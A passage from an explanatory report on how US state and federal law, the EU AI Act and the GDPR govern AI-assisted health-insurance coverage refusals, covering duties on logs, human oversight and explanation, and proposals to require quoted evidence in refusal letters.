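The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws in general. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation overriding many of them. The order exempts some subjects from that legislation, including child safety, but doesn't list health insurance among them.

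An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws in the table stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Insurance regulation may also be harder to displace than other AI rules because, under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a general federal law doesn't ordinarily override a state's insurance law unless it specifically concerns insurance. Arizona's law may be even harder to displace because it regulates the medical director's conduct, whether or not the payer uses AI.

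### Logs and oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed duties on records and oversight. They apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

- **Logs.** The system must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation (Article 12). The maker and the organization using it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.
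- **Transparency.** The maker must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations and help users interpret its output (Article 13).
- **Human oversight.** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output (Article 14). They also need the training and authority to do this (Article 26).
- **Explanation.** A person whom a decision significantly harms can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86).

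Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers rushed the amendment through to take effect before the original deadline of August 2, 2026. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. They apply from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed duties, so its timing is less clear, but a patient would find it hard to use before the rules on what counts as high-risk apply.

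Annex III includes systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. An agent that checked the injection request for a public insurer would probably be covered. The entry for private health insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing, so a private insurer could face the high-risk rules for using AI to set a patient's premium but not for using it to refuse the injection.

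The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. A vendor might argue that finding a referral in a file is such a task. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and evaluating a patient's health from their records may well count as profiling. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

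Even where the duties apply, they leave out important details. Article 12 doesn't specify that the log must contain an agent's search terms, the passages it retrieved or the files it couldn't read. A log of times and error messages might therefore comply, yet leave a reviewer unable to check a finding of "not documented". Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough, since a dispute over a refusal can last longer. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias could be reduced to a training course, and the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that training isn't enough.

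The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, may do more about human sign-offs that involve no real review. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. By analogy, the restriction might still apply to a payer whose staff sign each decision but almost always follow an agent's finding. The court hasn't applied this reasoning to a coverage decision, and White & Case notes that amendments to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

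### Whether rules should demand more

None of these rules requires a calibrated confidence level, or proof that a cited passage supports its claim. The closest requirements concern accuracy in general. In the EU, makers of high-risk systems must declare how accurate their systems are and how they measured that accuracy, but a single overall figure might be enough. Accuracy in the hospital audits varied widely between questions, so a payer could learn little about criterion C from an overall figure.

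A law requiring AI systems to show calibrated confidence could easily fail to help reviewers. A vendor could comply by attaching the system's average accuracy to every finding, which wouldn't show reviewers which findings are more likely to be wrong. Lawmakers would also have to specify which statement the number describes and who decides whether that statement was right.

The case for requiring evidence in the refusal letter is stronger. For a finding that contradicts the request, the payer could quote the passage it relied on and give the page number. For a finding of "not documented", it could list the files that the agent or reviewer opened and any that they couldn't read. Software that keeps a proper trace already has this information, so the extra cost should be modest. The physician could then spot a missing "not" or an unread attachment without filing an appeal.

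A physician who receives a refusal letter has a much stronger reason to read a quotation in it than clinicians had to read the source attributes ONC required. The quotation concerns one patient, and the physician has to decide whether to resubmit. Source attributes described software in general to people who were busy treating patients. ONC's conclusion that clinicians had ignored them is therefore a weaker argument against quotations than against long disclosures, which could make the one useful line hard to find.

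Developers' complaint about unequal treatment also matters because a payer could avoid an AI-only duty to show evidence by switching to a simple matching rule like Cigna's PxDx. A duty that applied to every refusal would cover those made by language models, matching rules or human reviewers.

A strict reading of Texas's law would bar software from contributing to a refusal at all. Such a ban would avoid the software's risks, but it would also stop a payer's reviewers from using a tool that might have found the discharge letter and prevented a wrongful denial, much as the courthouse tool reduced wrongful rejections.

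Regulators could instead require payers to have independent clinicians recheck a random sample of refusals against the full record, and to publish the share that were wrong. This would reveal careless signatures without anyone having to define an adequate review. A large insurer could easily afford these checks, but a small plan might not.
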